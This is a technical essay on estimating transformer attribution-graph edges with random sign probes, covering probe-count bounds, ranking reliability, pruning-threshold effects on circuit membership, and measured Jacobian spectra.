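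The error that one probe adds to the edge from s to t is the sum of z_t·z_t′·A(s,t′) over all other targets t′. Every term contains the same sign z_t, so the terms look dependent. But multiplying a set of independent random signs by one further random sign leaves them independent, as Hallman, Ipsen and Saibaba (2022), in *Monte Carlo Methods for Estimating the Diagonal of a Real Symmetric Matrix*, prove. The average error over p probes is therefore a sum of independent terms, each equal to +A(s,t′)/p or −A(s,t′)/p with equal chance. The rest takes three steps:

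1. For one term of size a and any number λ, the expected value of exp(λ × term) is the average of exp(λa) and exp(−λa), which is at most exp(λ²a²/2).
2. The terms are independent, so these expected values multiply and the exponents add. For the whole error, the expected value of exp(λ × error) is at most exp(λ²R²/(2p)).
3. A positive quantity exceeds c times its average with probability at most 1/c (Markov's inequality). The error therefore exceeds η with probability at most exp(λ²R²/(2p) − λη). The best choice of λ is pη²/R² divided by η, or pη/R², and it gives exp(−pη²/(2R²)).

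Doubling this to cover errors in both directions gives

P(|error| ≥ η) ≤ 2 exp(−pη²/(2R²))

Errors that obey a bound of this kind are called sub-Gaussian, because large ones become rare about as fast as they do under a normal distribution. For N edges, the chance that at least one of them fails is no more than the sum of their separate chances. Setting that sum to δ and solving for p gives the number of probes:

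p ≥ 2R² ln(2N/δ)/η²

Baston and Nakatsukasa prove the same formula for N entries of a diagonal. R differs from source to source, so the allowed error η is easiest to state as a fraction of each source's R.

The number of probes now grows only logarithmically with the number of edges, N. At δ = 0.05, estimating one edge to within R/10 takes about 740 probes, a million edges take about 3,500, and ten million take about 4,000. If R/3 is accurate enough, a million edges take about 315.

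A better proof wouldn't lower these counts much. Even if the noise were exactly normal, keeping all of a million edges within R/10 would still take about 3,000 probes by the same argument. Requiring only 95% of the edges to be within R/10 lowers the count to about 380 with normal noise, but leaves 50,000 of the million outside.

### The break-even with exact computation

At circuit-tracer's default cap, the exact graph takes about 7,500 backward passes. An error of R/10 takes 3,500 probes, a little under half that number, and an error of R/3 takes 315, or about 4% of it.

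If each probe takes twice the compute of an average exact pass, 3,500 probes take almost as much compute as 7,500 exact passes and still leave an error in every edge. Under that assumption, probes stop saving compute once the target error falls to about R/10. If a probe takes the same compute as an exact pass, they stop saving compute at about R/15.

If every error is below η, an edge of size 2η or more always gets a larger estimate than an edge that doesn't exist. When η is R/3, this guarantee covers only edges larger than 2R/3, and a source can have at most two of those because the squares of its edge sizes add up to R². When η is R/10, it covers edges larger than R/5, of which a source has fewer than 25. If a source has 1,000 equal edges, telling them apart from missing ones would take about 140,000 probes, nearly nineteen times the computation needed to find the edges exactly.

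This kind of failure also occurs when estimating traces that can be positive or negative. In *On randomized trace estimates for indefinite matrices with an application to determinants*, Cortinovis and Kressner (2020) give a simple matrix, with ones along the diagonal from the top right corner to the bottom left and zeros elsewhere, for which the number of probes must grow in proportion to the matrix's size to keep the absolute error fixed. They also point out that an earlier guarantee for estimating determinants required a number of probes that grew with the square of the size, so it would have been better to compute each diagonal entry exactly.

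Probes save more passes on long prompts if the allowed error is a fixed fraction of R. With 100,000 features there are up to 10 billion ordered pairs, and the formula gives about 5,300 probes for an error of R/10, about a nineteenth of the 100,000 passes needed for an exact result. However, R grows when a source gains targets. If the new edges are about as strong as the old ones, R² rises in proportion to the number of targets, and so does the number of probes needed to hold the error to a fixed absolute size. The saving then disappears, unless the source's effect stays concentrated on a few targets.

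### Bounds for the other estimators

For the squared size of a Jacobian block, one can ask for a relative error, such as 10% of the true value. The block's squared size is the trace of J′J, a positive semidefinite matrix, which means that z′J′Jz is never negative for any z. For such matrices, Avron and Toledo proved that 6 ln(2r/δ)/ε² sign probes give a relative error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, where r is the rank. Roosta-Khorasani and Ascher (2013), in *Improved bounds on sample size for implicit matrix trace estimators*, removed the rank:

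p ≥ 6 ln(2/δ)/ε²

For a block of rank 2,000, a relative error of 10% and δ = 0.05, this reduces the count from about 6,800 to about 2,200. The new formula holds for every positive semidefinite matrix, so it gives a higher count than some matrices need. Cortinovis and Kressner replace the 6 with 8(1 + ε)μ, where μ is the share of the block's squared size that lies in its strongest direction. If μ is 0.1, about 325 probes are enough. If μ is 1, their formula gives about 3,250, which is more than the 2,200 from the formula with the 6. The two formulas give the same count when μ is about 0.7.

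Relative error makes sense here because the trace of J′J can be zero only if the whole block is zero, and then every probe returns exactly zero. A signed edge has no such property. When the probe goes into the residual stream, the edge c·e is the trace of the matrix ce′. The symmetric version of this matrix has two eigenvalues that can differ from zero:

(c·e + ‖c‖‖e‖)/2 and (c·e − ‖c‖‖e‖)/2

The matrix is indefinite, meaning it has both a positive and a negative eigenvalue, unless the source's contribution c points in the same direction as the encoder vector e or directly opposite to it. The bounds of Avron and Toledo and of Roosta-Khorasani and Ascher don't apply to indefinite matrices. Cortinovis and Kressner call a relative-error guarantee unrealistic for these matrices because the estimate can have a nonzero error even when the trace is zero.

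With signs on the targets the same difficulty shows up as a cost. Hallman and colleagues give a relative version of the single-entry bound, which in the notation of edges is

p ≥ 2 · (R² − A²)/A² · ln(2/δ)/ε²

where A is the edge being estimated. Getting within 50% of an edge that carries half of its source's squared outgoing norm takes about 30 probes. For an edge that carries 1%, it takes about 2,900, and for a missing edge no number is enough. A single relative error for the whole graph would therefore be meaningless.

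The stream probe also has a different kind of noise. Its error is a sum of products of pairs of signs, and there is no common sign to factor out, so the argument for target signs doesn't carry over. The Hanson–Wright inequality covers sums of this kind. Moderate errors have roughly normal tails, but the probability of very large ones falls more slowly, as a plain exponential of the error instead of its square. Cortinovis and Kressner prove a version with explicit constants. In a wide stream where no few coordinates dominate, it asks for about

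4 (L²/η²)(1 + η/L) ln(2N/δ)

probes, where L is the product of the lengths of c and e. A million edges at an error of L/10 would take about 7,700 probes at a single site, where the exact method needs a handful of passes.

The slower tail matters most when there are few probes. *XConv* (Thatipelli, Sam and colleagues, 2021) uses random probes to reduce the memory needed to train image networks, and extends Cortinovis and Kressner's Gaussian-probe bound to non-symmetric matrices. The extended bound has one term that falls as 1/p and another that falls as 1/√p. For a matrix like ce′, at δ = 0.05, the 1/p term is larger until about 15 probes. With fewer probes than that, it isn't safe to treat twice the standard deviation as the limit of a plausible error.

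For a single estimate and δ = 0.05, the bounds compare as follows:

| Quantity | Bound that fits | Kind of error it limits | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge, signs on the targets | Sub-Gaussian | Absolute, as a fraction of R | 740 for R/10 |
| Edge, probe in the stream | Hanson–Wright, for indefinite matrices | Absolute, as a fraction of L | 1,600 for L/10 |
| Squared size of a block | Positive semidefinite trace bound | Relative | 2,200 for 10% |

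The diagonal bound of Dharangutte and Musco limits the total error over a diagonal, meaning the square root of the summed squared errors, to a constant times √(ln(2/δ)/p) times the size of the off-diagonal part. We can apply it to all the edges of one source by writing the list of edges into every row of a square matrix, so that the diagonal is that list. The number of entries doesn't appear in the logarithm, which improves on the bound that Baston and Nakatsukasa obtained by adding up separate chances of failure. The bound is suited to average accuracy but not to ranking, because a small total error can be almost entirely in one edge, and one bad edge is enough to make the top of the list wrong. The theorem also leaves its constant unspecified, so we can't use it to calculate a probe count.

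### The gap between two edges

Whether an error changes a ranking depends on the gap, the difference in size between the edges being compared. When the gap is large, very few probes can be enough. *Q-WAM* (Akbari, Akbari et al., 2026) compresses models that control robots, and has to choose which parts to keep at higher precision. It scores each part by how strongly small errors in it would change the robot's action. An exact score takes 448 backward passes per input, so *Q-WAM* uses 12 random probes instead. Its matrices are close to the worst case for trace estimation, in which 12 probes leave a standard deviation of about 40%. But the scores being compared differ by factors of ten to ten thousand, and they are also averaged over 10,919 inputs. An attribution graph isn't averaged over many inputs like this, and two neighboring edges in a ranking may differ by only a few percent.

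Consider two edges from the same source, with sizes a and b, both positive. If a probe gives the two targets the same sign, it produces the same estimate for both and so can't help to order them. Only the probes that give them opposite signs carry information about their order, and that is about half of them. (If the edges themselves have opposite signs and we rank by size, it is the other half.)

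The variances of the two estimates are R² − a² and R² − b² for one probe. The errors also have a covariance of ab, because each estimate contains the other edge as part of its noise. Baston and Nakatsukasa derive the corresponding term for two diagonal entries. The variance of the difference between the estimates is therefore

2R² − (a + b)²

If we require the gap to be at least two standard errors, the number of probes is

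p = 4 (2R² − (a + b)²)/(a − b)²

With roughly normal noise, two standard errors leave about a 2% chance that the estimates come out in the wrong order.

Suppose that a source's edges have sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, a pattern chosen because it has a few strong edges and a long tail. The squares add up to about 1.645, so R is about 1.28, and the strongest edge accounts for 61% of R². These should be good conditions for random probes.

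| Edges compared | Gap | Probes for two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd | 0.5 | 17 |
| 2nd and 3rd | 0.167 | 370 |
| 3rd and 4th | 0.083 | 1,700 |
| 4th and 5th | 0.05 | 4,900 |
| 5th and 6th | 0.033 | 11,400 |
| 10th and 20th | 0.05 | 5,200 |
| 10th and 11th | 0.0091 | 157,000 |

Separating the first edge from the second takes 17 probes, but separating the fifth from the sixth takes more probes than the 7,500 passes needed to compute the graph exactly. Further down the ranking, the number of probes needed to separate neighboring edges is about 13 times the fourth power of the rank. Separating an edge from another half its size takes far fewer, about 53 times the square of the rank.

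If edge sizes fall off more steeply, ranking the top edges takes fewer probes, but ranking the lower ones takes more. With sizes of 1, 1/4, 1/9, ..., separating the first two edges takes only 5 probes, but separating the 10th and 11th takes 2.9 million, because the gap between them is tiny and the strongest edge still causes most of the noise. Few readers would care about that gap, since the 10th edge is only 1% the size of the first.

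The table also applies to a list of the edges entering one target if the signs are on the sources and R is the target's incoming norm, defined in the same way from those edges. If the signs are on the targets, the number of probes needed also depends on how the sources' errors are related.

### What shared probes do to the errors

All the estimates in a sketch come from the same probes, so their errors are correlated. The formula for N edges still holds, because the chance that at least one edge fails can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, whether or not the failures are independent. But the correlations affect comparisons between edges.

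Sharing probes between edges within one source helps, but only near the top of the ranking. With independent probes for each edge, the covariance ab would be zero, and separating the 1st edge from the 2nd in the example would take 33 probes instead of 17. For the 10th and 20th edges, which are small compared with R, sharing makes a difference of less than 1%.

If two sources have edges into the same target, the errors in the two edge estimates have a correlation equal to the cosine of the angle between the sources' lists of other outgoing edges. Suppose both sources have outgoing norm R, and their edges into the target are small compared with R. With a cosine of 0, the variance of the difference between the two estimates is about 2R² for one probe. With a cosine of 0.9 it falls to 0.2R², so the comparison needs a tenth as many probes. With a cosine of −0.9 it rises to 3.8R². If the two edges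 have opposite signs and we compare their sizes, the variance is instead 3.8R² at a cosine of 0.9 and 0.2R² at −0.9.

If six features for Texas act on the rest of the graph in nearly the same way, noise that gives one of them a false edge into some target will tend to give the other five the same false edge. A reader would take the six matching edges as confirmation, even though they come from a single error. Adding the edges doesn't average the noise away either. The standard deviation of the sum is close to six times that of one edge, whereas with independent errors it would be about 2.4 times.

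The same problem arises with larger nodes. Thatipelli and colleagues estimate the traces of many blocks of a matrix from probes that each cover a whole row of blocks. Their error bound for one block includes the sizes of all the other blocks in its row, an effect they call crosstalk. A weak block in a row with strong ones is therefore hard to estimate, just as a weak edge from a strong source is.

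### Full order, exact set or approximate set

The two-standard-error rule applies to one pair of edges chosen in advance, but ranking a list compares every edge with all the others. In the example, 17 probes separate the 1st edge from the 2nd, but suppose the source has 7,500 targets. After 17 probes, the estimate for a very weak edge has a standard deviation of about 0.31, so an estimate larger than 1 is a little over three standard deviations out. With thousands of weak edges, about ten will get estimates that large by chance, and the strongest real edge could rank below some of them. Around 50 probes would reliably rank it first if the noise is roughly normal. The sub-Gaussian formula guarantees this with 95% probability at about 660 probes.

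How many probes a ranking takes therefore depends on how much of the ranking has to be right.

Recovering the full order requires ranking every pair of neighboring edges correctly, including the smallest. If 7,500 edges have sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the last two differ by about 2 × 10⁻⁸, and telling them apart would take about 4 × 10¹⁶ probes. Random probing is therefore useless for recovering the full order, but no sensible account of a mechanism depends on which of two negligible edges is smaller.

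Recovering the exact top-k set means keeping the same k edges as the exact graph, in any order. The set must be right if every error is smaller than half the gap between the last edge kept and the first one dropped, so we can use half that gap as η in the formula. For the top ten edges of this source, this requires about two million probes at δ = 0.05, compared with 157,000 for the 10th and 11th edges alone. Both figures are far above 7,500. They would be much smaller if there were a large gap after the tenth edge, but a cutoff chosen for convenience may not fall at one.

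An approximate top-k set allows mistakes between edges of similar size. Suppose that every error is below η and we keep the k largest estimates. Every edge we keep is then at most 2η smaller than the true k-th edge. If an edge were smaller than that, its estimate would fall below those of all k edges in the true top-k set, so we would not have kept it. By the same argument, we keep every edge that exceeds the true (k+1)-th edge by more than 2η.

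For the top ten in the example, setting η to a quarter of the 10th edge ensures that every edge kept is at least half as large as the 10th, so all ten come from the true top 20. The formula gives about 66,000 probes, which guarantees against every possible failure but is more than one would need in practice. It takes 5,200 probes to separate the 10th edge from the 20th, and with that many, a normal approximation puts the chance that any edge from outside the top 20 gets in at no more than a few percent. But with 1,000 probes, about a hundred targets outside the top ten would have estimates larger than the 10th edge, and several of them would displace real members of the top ten. The list goes from useless to good over a fairly narrow range of probe counts, and even the good list takes 5,200 probes, compared with 7,500 exact passes.

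| Result wanted for one source with 7,500 edges | One critical pair, two standard errors | Guarantee for all edges, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| The strongest edge | 17 | 660 |
| Top ten, approximately (all from the true top 20) | 5,200 | 66,000 |
| Top ten, exactly | 157,000 | 2 million |

These counts are for a single source. Guaranteeing the result for all sources together would raise N and somewhat increase the values in the last column.

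Most circuit claims need only an approximate set of top edges. The two-step account of Dallas and Austin, for example, holds as long as the set includes the main Texas features. If an explanation gives a single feature as the main cause of another, only the top edge has to be right, and probes usually find it when it is much stronger than the rest. Comparisons that count how many edges two circuits share need either the exact set or a rule that doesn't count near-ties as disagreements.

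Some claims depend on an edge being absent or weak. To argue that Dallas affects Austin mainly through Texas, a researcher has to show that the direct edge is small. That depends on the absolute error in the edge's estimate, so a stable ranking doesn't help. If the researcher picks the edge before looking at the estimates, N is 1 and about 740 probes limit the error to R/10 with 95% probability. If the researcher notices the edge because its estimate stands out, N has to include every edge that could have stood out, and the number of probes needed goes back up to about 3,500 for a million edges.

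## When does probe noise change which nodes and edges belong to the circuit?

To choose the circuit, the pruning step scores each node by its influence on the output along every path, rather than simply keeping the largest edges. An error in one edge therefore changes the scores of many nodes. Even when the errors in the edges average to zero, the resulting errors in the scores do not.

### The pruning algorithm

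Ameisen and colleagues prune the nodes first and then the edges:

1. Replace every edge weight with its absolute value.
2. Divide each target's incoming edges by their sum, so that they add up to 1. Each edge is now a share of its target's input.
3. Multiply the shares along every path from a node to a logit and add up the results. This is the node's influence on that logit.
4. Weight the influence on each logit by the probability the model gives to that token, and add up.
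5. Sort the nodes by this score and keep the top ones until they account for about 80% of the total.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 4 on the remaining nodes. Score each edge by its share times the score of its target, and keep the top edges until they account for about 98% of the total.

If W is the table of shares, step 3 amounts to computing

W + W² + W³ + ... = (I − W)⁻¹ − I

where each power adds the paths that are one step longer. To picture influence, imagine walking backward from a logit, choosing one of the current node's sources at each step with a probability equal to its share. A node's influence is the chance that the walk passes through it.

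Suppose a logit has an edge of 3 from feature F and an edge of −1 from feature G. By absolute value, their shares are 0.75 and 0.25. F has an edge of 2 from each of two tokens, while G has an edge of 0.1 from the first token and −0.3 from the second. The first token's influence is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.44, and the second's is about 0.56. G drops out because it has the lowest influence of the four nodes.

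Most of the usual five-hundredfold reduction in edges comes from cutting nodes. This leaves a tenth of the nodes, with about a hundredth of the edges between them, so cutting edges reduces the count only by a further factor of 5. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary. Hanna and Ameisen use the same two thresholds, but Palit and colleagues use 95% for edges, as does the example code by Hanna and colleagues.

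Influence is a reasonable quantity to estimate. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in turn and measured how much the model's output changed. A feature's influence predicted this change better than its direct edge to the logit did, and both predicted it better than its activation did.

### How noise turns into false weight

Suppose an edge is zero, and its estimate is equally likely to be +0.001 or −0.001. The estimate is right on average, but its absolute value is always 0.001. Step 1 thus turns noise around zero into positive weight, and averaging over many edges doesn't remove it. With roughly normal noise, the effect is limited to weak edges:

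| True size of the edge, in standard deviations of the noise | Average absolute value of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 2.02 |
| 3 | 3.00 |

A typical target has a few strong sources and thousands of weak ones. Suppose a target has 20 real edges of 0.05 each, which sum to 1, and 5,000 other possible sources whose edges are practically zero. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.001, each real edge is accurate to about 2%. But the noise also gives each near-zero edge an average absolute weight of about 0.8 × 0.001, which adds up to about 4 across all 5,000. The real edges' share of the target's input therefore falls from about 100% to 20%.

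In this example, every true edge still ranks above every false one, since no false edge comes close to 0.05. The errors come from keeping edges until they reach a set share of the total. In the exact graph, 16 of the 20 sources reach 80%, but in the estimated graph all 20 reach only 20%, so the algorithm has to add about 2,240 false sources to reach 80%. Keeping the 20 largest edges would have selected the correct 20 sources.

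Noise this low is also hard to achieve. If the random signs are on the targets, the standard deviation is about the source's outgoing norm divided by the square root of the number of probes. With 100 probes, it falls to 0.001 only for sources whose outgoing norm is 0.01 or less, and a source with a norm of 0.1 needs 10,000 probes. False weight is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of probes, so raising the real edges' share from 20% to 80% takes about 250 times as many probes.

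Putting the signs on the sources is worse here. The noise then depends on the target's incoming norm, which is about 0.22 in the example, and reducing the noise to 0.001 takes 50,000 probes. For k equal real edges among N possible sources, the real edges' share reaches one half at about 0.64 N²/k probes, or 800,000 here.

When the random signs are on the targets, targets with the same possible sources receive about the same amount of false weight, however strong their real edges are. If that amount is 4, real edges make up 91% of a target's incoming weight when they sum to 40, but only 20% when they sum to 1. Most of the false weight goes to sources with large outgoing norms, which a reader of the sketched circuit could easily mistake for hubs.

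### Errors along a path

The shares multiply along a path, so the loss compounds. If every target on a path keeps the same proportion of its input for real sources, the influence that remains on real paths is as follows:

| Real share at each target | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps | After 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 73% | 59% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 51% | 33% |
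| 50% | 50% | 25% | 13% | 3% |
| 20% | 20% | 4% | 0.8% | 0.03% |

This eventually damages the ranking too. Suppose the example repeats at every step, with 20 real sources per target and a false weight of 4. Real features three steps from the logit then have an influence of about 0.0004 each, and more than 200 false sources one step from the logit exceed that by chance. The features nearest the output still rank high, but the early steps of the computation are lost among false sources. In the Dallas example, those steps would show how the model got from the city to the state.

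A few exact passes from the logits would remove the noise from the last step but not from earlier steps. Shorter paths would help more. Ameisen and colleagues note that the skip connections in a cross-layer transcoder allow shorter paths than per-layer transcoders do. Its graphs should therefore be less affected by noise, though nobody seems to have measured this.

Before pruning, a program must also discard the estimates for impossible edges, which run from a later node to an earlier one. Otherwise the graph has loops, so a backward walk can visit the same node repeatedly and influence no longer has its usual meaning.

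### Where the two cuts fall

Probe noise is most likely to change circuit membership for nodes and edges with scores near a cutoff. No source gives the distribution of scores in a typical language-model graph, so the figures below assume that scores fall off as a power of rank. The exponents, 1.1 for nodes and 1.35 for edges, reproduce the usual reductions for a graph with 3,000 nodes and about two million edges.

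| | Node cut at 80% | Edge cut at 98% |
|---|---|---|
| Number kept | 300 of 3,000 | 4,000 of 20,000 |
| Lowest score kept, compared with the highest | 1/530 | 1/73,000 |
| Gap to the next score | 0.4% | 0.03% |
| Number replaced if every score has 10% noise | 11 | 120 |

The 98% edge cut falls far down the list, where the gaps between scores are smallest. Separating neighboring edges there takes far more probes than computing the graph exactly. With equal relative noise, though, the node and edge cuts would swap a similar proportion of their members, 3% to 4%. The edge cut is more fragile because its relative noise is probably far above 10%. A node's influence adds up many edges, while a weak edge's score depends on one small estimate, which may be mostly noise.

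*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traced features of the text-to-image model FLUX.1[schnell] and pruned the graphs with the same 80% and 98% thresholds. Across 86 graphs, pruning reduced the number of nodes by a factor of about 2.4 and the number of edges by a factor of about 10. These reductions are smaller than for language models, partly because the graphs were already compact: Mazur and colleagues had limited each one to 1,000 exact backward passes and merged the copies of a feature at different positions.

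They also checked how closely the incoming edges added up to the traced feature's input. For features in the image part of the model, the sum was off by an average of 7.9% before pruning and 12.4% after. For features in the text part, it was off by 5.1% before and 9.1% after. Removing nine edges out of ten therefore raised the error by only about 4 percentage points. But omitted positive and negative edges can cancel in this sum, so a small error doesn't prove that little was lost.

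One of their tests comes close to showing what false weight does. On 30 targets, they raised the budget from 500 exact passes to 1,500. The rank correlation between the graph's influence scores and the effects of switching features off rose only from 0.658 to 0.691, but the number of nodes left after pruning more than doubled, from 317 to 652. The extra passes added sources, and because pruning keeps enough nodes to reach a set share of the total, more nodes stayed in the graph. Probe noise has a similar effect on circuit size, although the sources it adds are not real. Two circuits can differ greatly in size and still predict interventions about equally well.

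Mazur and colleagues cut nodes separately for the image and text parts. Image features dominate the deep layers, and text features are concentrated in the early ones. A single cut can therefore remove all the features of one kind from a whole range of layers, even when they take part in the computation. False weight could cause the same problem in a language model if it raised scores more in some layers than in others.

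### Discarding weak estimates

The obvious remedy is to set an estimate to zero unless it clearly exceeds its noise. In the example with 20 real edges, dropping estimates below three standard deviations of their noise leaves about 14 false edges with a total weight of 0.04, and the real edges' share recovers to 96%.

The effect of probe noise depends on whether the cutoff is a fixed size or a share of the total. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers both for graphs whose nodes are whole hidden states. One setting keeps every edge above a fixed absolute size, and the other keeps the largest edges between each pair of layers until they cover a chosen share of the total. When the edges are exact, the share cutoff has the advantage of adapting to layers with different scales. On the noisy edges of the example, a fixed cutoff of 0.005 would keep the 20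 real edges and almost certainly nothing else, while a 98% share would also keep about 4,100 false edges.

Discarding weak estimates makes the strong edges look too important when the weak edges are real. Suppose the 5,000 weak sources each have a true edge of 0.0002. Together they make up half of the target's input, but each edge is far below the noise. The threshold removes nearly all of them, so the 20 strong edges appear to explain about 95% of the input when they really explain 50%. Without the threshold, they would appear to explain about 20%. A sketch this noisy can't show whether an individual weak edge is real.

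Real graphs have some weight in this tail. Mazur and colleagues drop all edges below 0.001 as they build the graph. Before pruning, the median error is 6.5% for image features and 4.2% for text features, and they attribute nearly all of it to such cutoffs. These errors are again signed sums, so the total absolute weight of the dropped edges could be considerably larger.

Measuring the noise floor can greatly change which features count as part of a circuit. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) edited single facts in Gemma-2 (2B), such as moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome, and compared the attribution graphs before and after. Over 500 edits, the features that counted as newly appeared made up 94.4% of the graph. The paper then measured how much activations changed on prompts that the edit was not meant to affect, which were about other subjects with the same original answer, such as other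 landmarks in Paris. When each feature had to exceed the 99th percentile of those changes, the proportion fell to 14.0%. This noise came from editing the model rather than from random probes, but it had the same effect of making nearly every feature look like part of the answer.

*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) describes another rule, which resamples the data, scores each edge on every resample, and keeps an edge only if the confidence interval for its average score clears a threshold. The interval's formula divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of resamples. That looks wrong to me as a measure of uncertainty about the data, because more resamples narrow the interval without adding data.

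 For probes, the same division is correct, since each new probe is a fresh measurement of the edge.

### Changing the thresholds on an exact graph

Circuit membership depends on the pruning thresholds, so it is uncertain even when the edges have no noise. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) measures this uncertainty by building one exact attribution graph and pruning it under several pairs of thresholds. Each edge gets a stability score, the fraction of the pruned graphs in which it survives. Edges with a score of 1 form the core, other edges with a score of at least 0.5 are classed as contingent, and the rest are classed as noise. Once the graph is built, pruning and scoring take about 0.2 seconds.

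If each setting loosens both the node and edge thresholds, every circuit contains the one before it, and the core is the circuit from the strictest setting. Parekh therefore also uses pairs of settings where one is stricter on nodes and the other is stricter on edges. For example, one setting keeps 60% of node influence and 99% of edge influence, while another keeps 90% and 95%.

In the nested case, only 625 edges survived all three settings (60%/95%, 80%/98% and 90%/99%), or 2.5% of the edges that appeared in any of them. About 6,200 more were contingent, and 73% fell into the noise class. Because the circuits are nested, these figures imply about 6,800 edges at the usual 80%/98% and about 25,000 at 90%/99%, so a modest change in two arbitrary numbers more than triples the number of edges.

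With nine crossed settings, the average overlap between two circuits (shared edges divided by edges in either circuit) was 0.33 on Gemma-2 (2B) and 0.35 on Llama-3.2 (1B). Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.33 share half their edges. With a grid of 25 settings, the core shrank to between 180 and 265 edges, which still accounted for 72% to 74% of the graph's total absolute edge weight. On average, these edges had about 70 times as much influence as edges that appeared in only one setting.

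Parekh then tested the core with activation patching on 20 prompts, copying the activations of the core's nodes from a prompt with a different answer and measuring how far the output moved toward that answer. The average shift was 19.4 for the core, 6.8 for the same number of random nodes, and 1.6 for nodes matched to the core on influence. Patching every node that appeared under any setting gave a shift of 34.2, so the core produced 57% of that shift. Oddly, the nodes matched on influence moved the output less than the random ones.

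These results support the core as a group, but an individual edge's stability score only weakly predicts the effect of removing that edge (rank correlation 0.29). The tests covered only small models and short factual prompts.

Edges in the core tend to be strong and far from any cutoff, so they should be the most likely to survive probe noise. But running the method on a single sketch can't reveal false edges, because every setting would prune the same noisy estimates, and a false edge with a large estimate would survive at every setting. Detecting such an edge requires a second sketch with new probes.

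### Strong paths and groups of features

The strongest paths are the most reliable part of a sketched circuit. Their edges are large compared with the noise, and false weight lowers the scores of all the edges into a given target by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. But a sketch can't easily support claims about proportions, such as that one path carries 60% of the influence on the answer.

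Exact graphs show a similar pattern under intervention. Mazur and colleagues compared the predicted influence of one feature on another with the actual effect of switching the first one off. For text features, the median linear correlation, which depends mostly on the strongest pairs, was 0.76. The median rank correlation, which counts all pairs equally, was 0.56. Among pairs with similar predicted influence, the real effects could differ by a factor of ten or more. When probe noise reorders the weak pairs, it therefore changes a ranking that was already unreliable.

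Losing one of a group of similar features to probe noise may matter little, because such features often work together. This suggests treating them as one node, or supernode. Friedman and Song found that patching a single feature rarely moved the output much, while patching the top 5% of nodes together had large effects. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that whole circuits can share as few as 21% of their edges and still produce equivalent outputs.

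With shared probes, how much grouping reduces the noise depends on which end of the edges we group. When the random signs are on the targets, similar sources receive similar errors, so adding up their edges into one target reduces the relative noise only slightly. These similar sources are also the ones most worth grouping. Grouping six sources would reduce the relative noise by a factor of about 2.4 if their errors were independent. The factor is only 1.3 if the cosine between the sources' lists of other outgoing edges is 0.5, and 1.04 if the cosine is 0.9.

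Grouping targets works better than grouping near-identical sources. If one source's edges to six different targets are small compared with the source's outgoing norm, their errors are nearly uncorrelated, so summing the edges reduces the relative noise by a factor of about 2.4. Summing all 36 edges between six near-identical sources and six targets still reduces it by a factor of only about 2.4, whereas independent errors would give a factor of 6. If the random signs are on the sources instead of the targets, the roles of sources and targets are reversed.

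Adding signed estimates before taking absolute values also reduces the false weight, because some of the noise cancels. Mazur and colleagues merge positions in this order, and a merged edge between image features combines about five separate edges. By a rough estimate, this could reduce the false weight by a factor of up to about 2.2. Merging can also hide real effects, since a feature that raises the target at one position and lowers it at another ends up with a small edge.

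A researcher who already knows which targets belong together doesn't need random probes. A single backward pass that injects the encoder vectors of all six targets at once, without random signs, gives the exact sum of each source's edges to the group.

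## How heavy-tailed are transformer Jacobians, and which guarantees fail?

The examples so far used tidy, invented patterns of edges. Real transformers are more lopsided. Their Jacobians stretch a few directions far more than the rest, and a few coordinates of the residual stream hold enormous values. Statisticians call quantities like these heavy-tailed and distrust averages of them, because one extreme value can outweigh all the others. Random probes depend on averaging, so heavy tails sound like bad news for them. Whether they are depends on what has the heavy tail:

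- **The singular values of a Jacobian**, which measure how much it stretches each direction. If a few are far larger than the rest, probes tend to give noisier estimates.
- **The sizes of the edges leaving a source.** If a few edges dominate, probes estimate those few well.
- **The errors that the probes produce.** If these were heavy-tailed, using more probes might not help. With random signs, they never are.

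### Why the bounds stay true

For a given prompt, the Jacobian is fixed, however extreme its entries, and only the probe signs are random. The error in an edge cannot exceed the sum of the absolute values of the source's other edges. Every estimate therefore has finite variance, and the sub-Gaussian bound on edge errors holds for any spectrum and any pattern of edges.

A truly heavy-tailed estimator would behave very differently. For example, the average of a million draws from a Cauchy distribution varies exactly as much as a single draw.

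Very unequal edges actually make large errors rarer, relative to the standard deviation. A common measure of tail weight is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of the error divided by the square of its variance. It is 3 for a normal distribution. For the error of one probe on an edge that doesn't exist, it is

3 − 2 Σ_t A(s,t)⁴ / R(s)⁴

which is always below 3. For edges of sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, it is about 2.2.

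Estimates of a block's squared size are more skewed. If one direction accounts for nearly the whole block and is spread over many coordinates, a single-probe estimate behaves like the square of a normal variable, so about 68% of estimates are too low and a few are several times too high. But the probability of a large error still falls exponentially with its size, and averaging over probes reduces the error as usual.

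All the bounds still hold when the network has heavy tails, but a bound can become useless because an error of R/10 is 100 times the size of an edge of R/1,000.

### Measured spectra

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026, *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*) computed exact Jacobians for every layer of three open models, using 1,000 text samples. They then multiplied the Jacobians together to find how a small change early in the model affects the final state of the residual stream. They counted the directions that matter using an entropy-based effective rank. For the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B alone, this rank was about 436 out of 4,096. For all layers together, it was 6.7 in Llama, which has 32 layers, 5.9 in Gemma 4 E4B, and about 42 in OLMo 3 7B.

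The entropy-based rank is never smaller than the effective rank that determines probe noise, and it can be much larger. If Llama's singular values followed a power law, an entropy-based rank of 6.7 would imply an exponent a little above 0.9 and an effective rank of about 3.

Training produces much of this concentration. Before training, OLMo's full product had a rank of about 326, nearly eight times the value after training. Fernando and Guitchounts describe the drop as two orders of magnitude, but that fits only a comparison with the last layer of the untrained model, which had a rank of about 4,006. They kept at most 512 directions when multiplying the layers, so the figure of 326 may be too low. They also don't specify whether they multiplied Jacobians from single inputs or averages over all 1,000, which could matter a lot.

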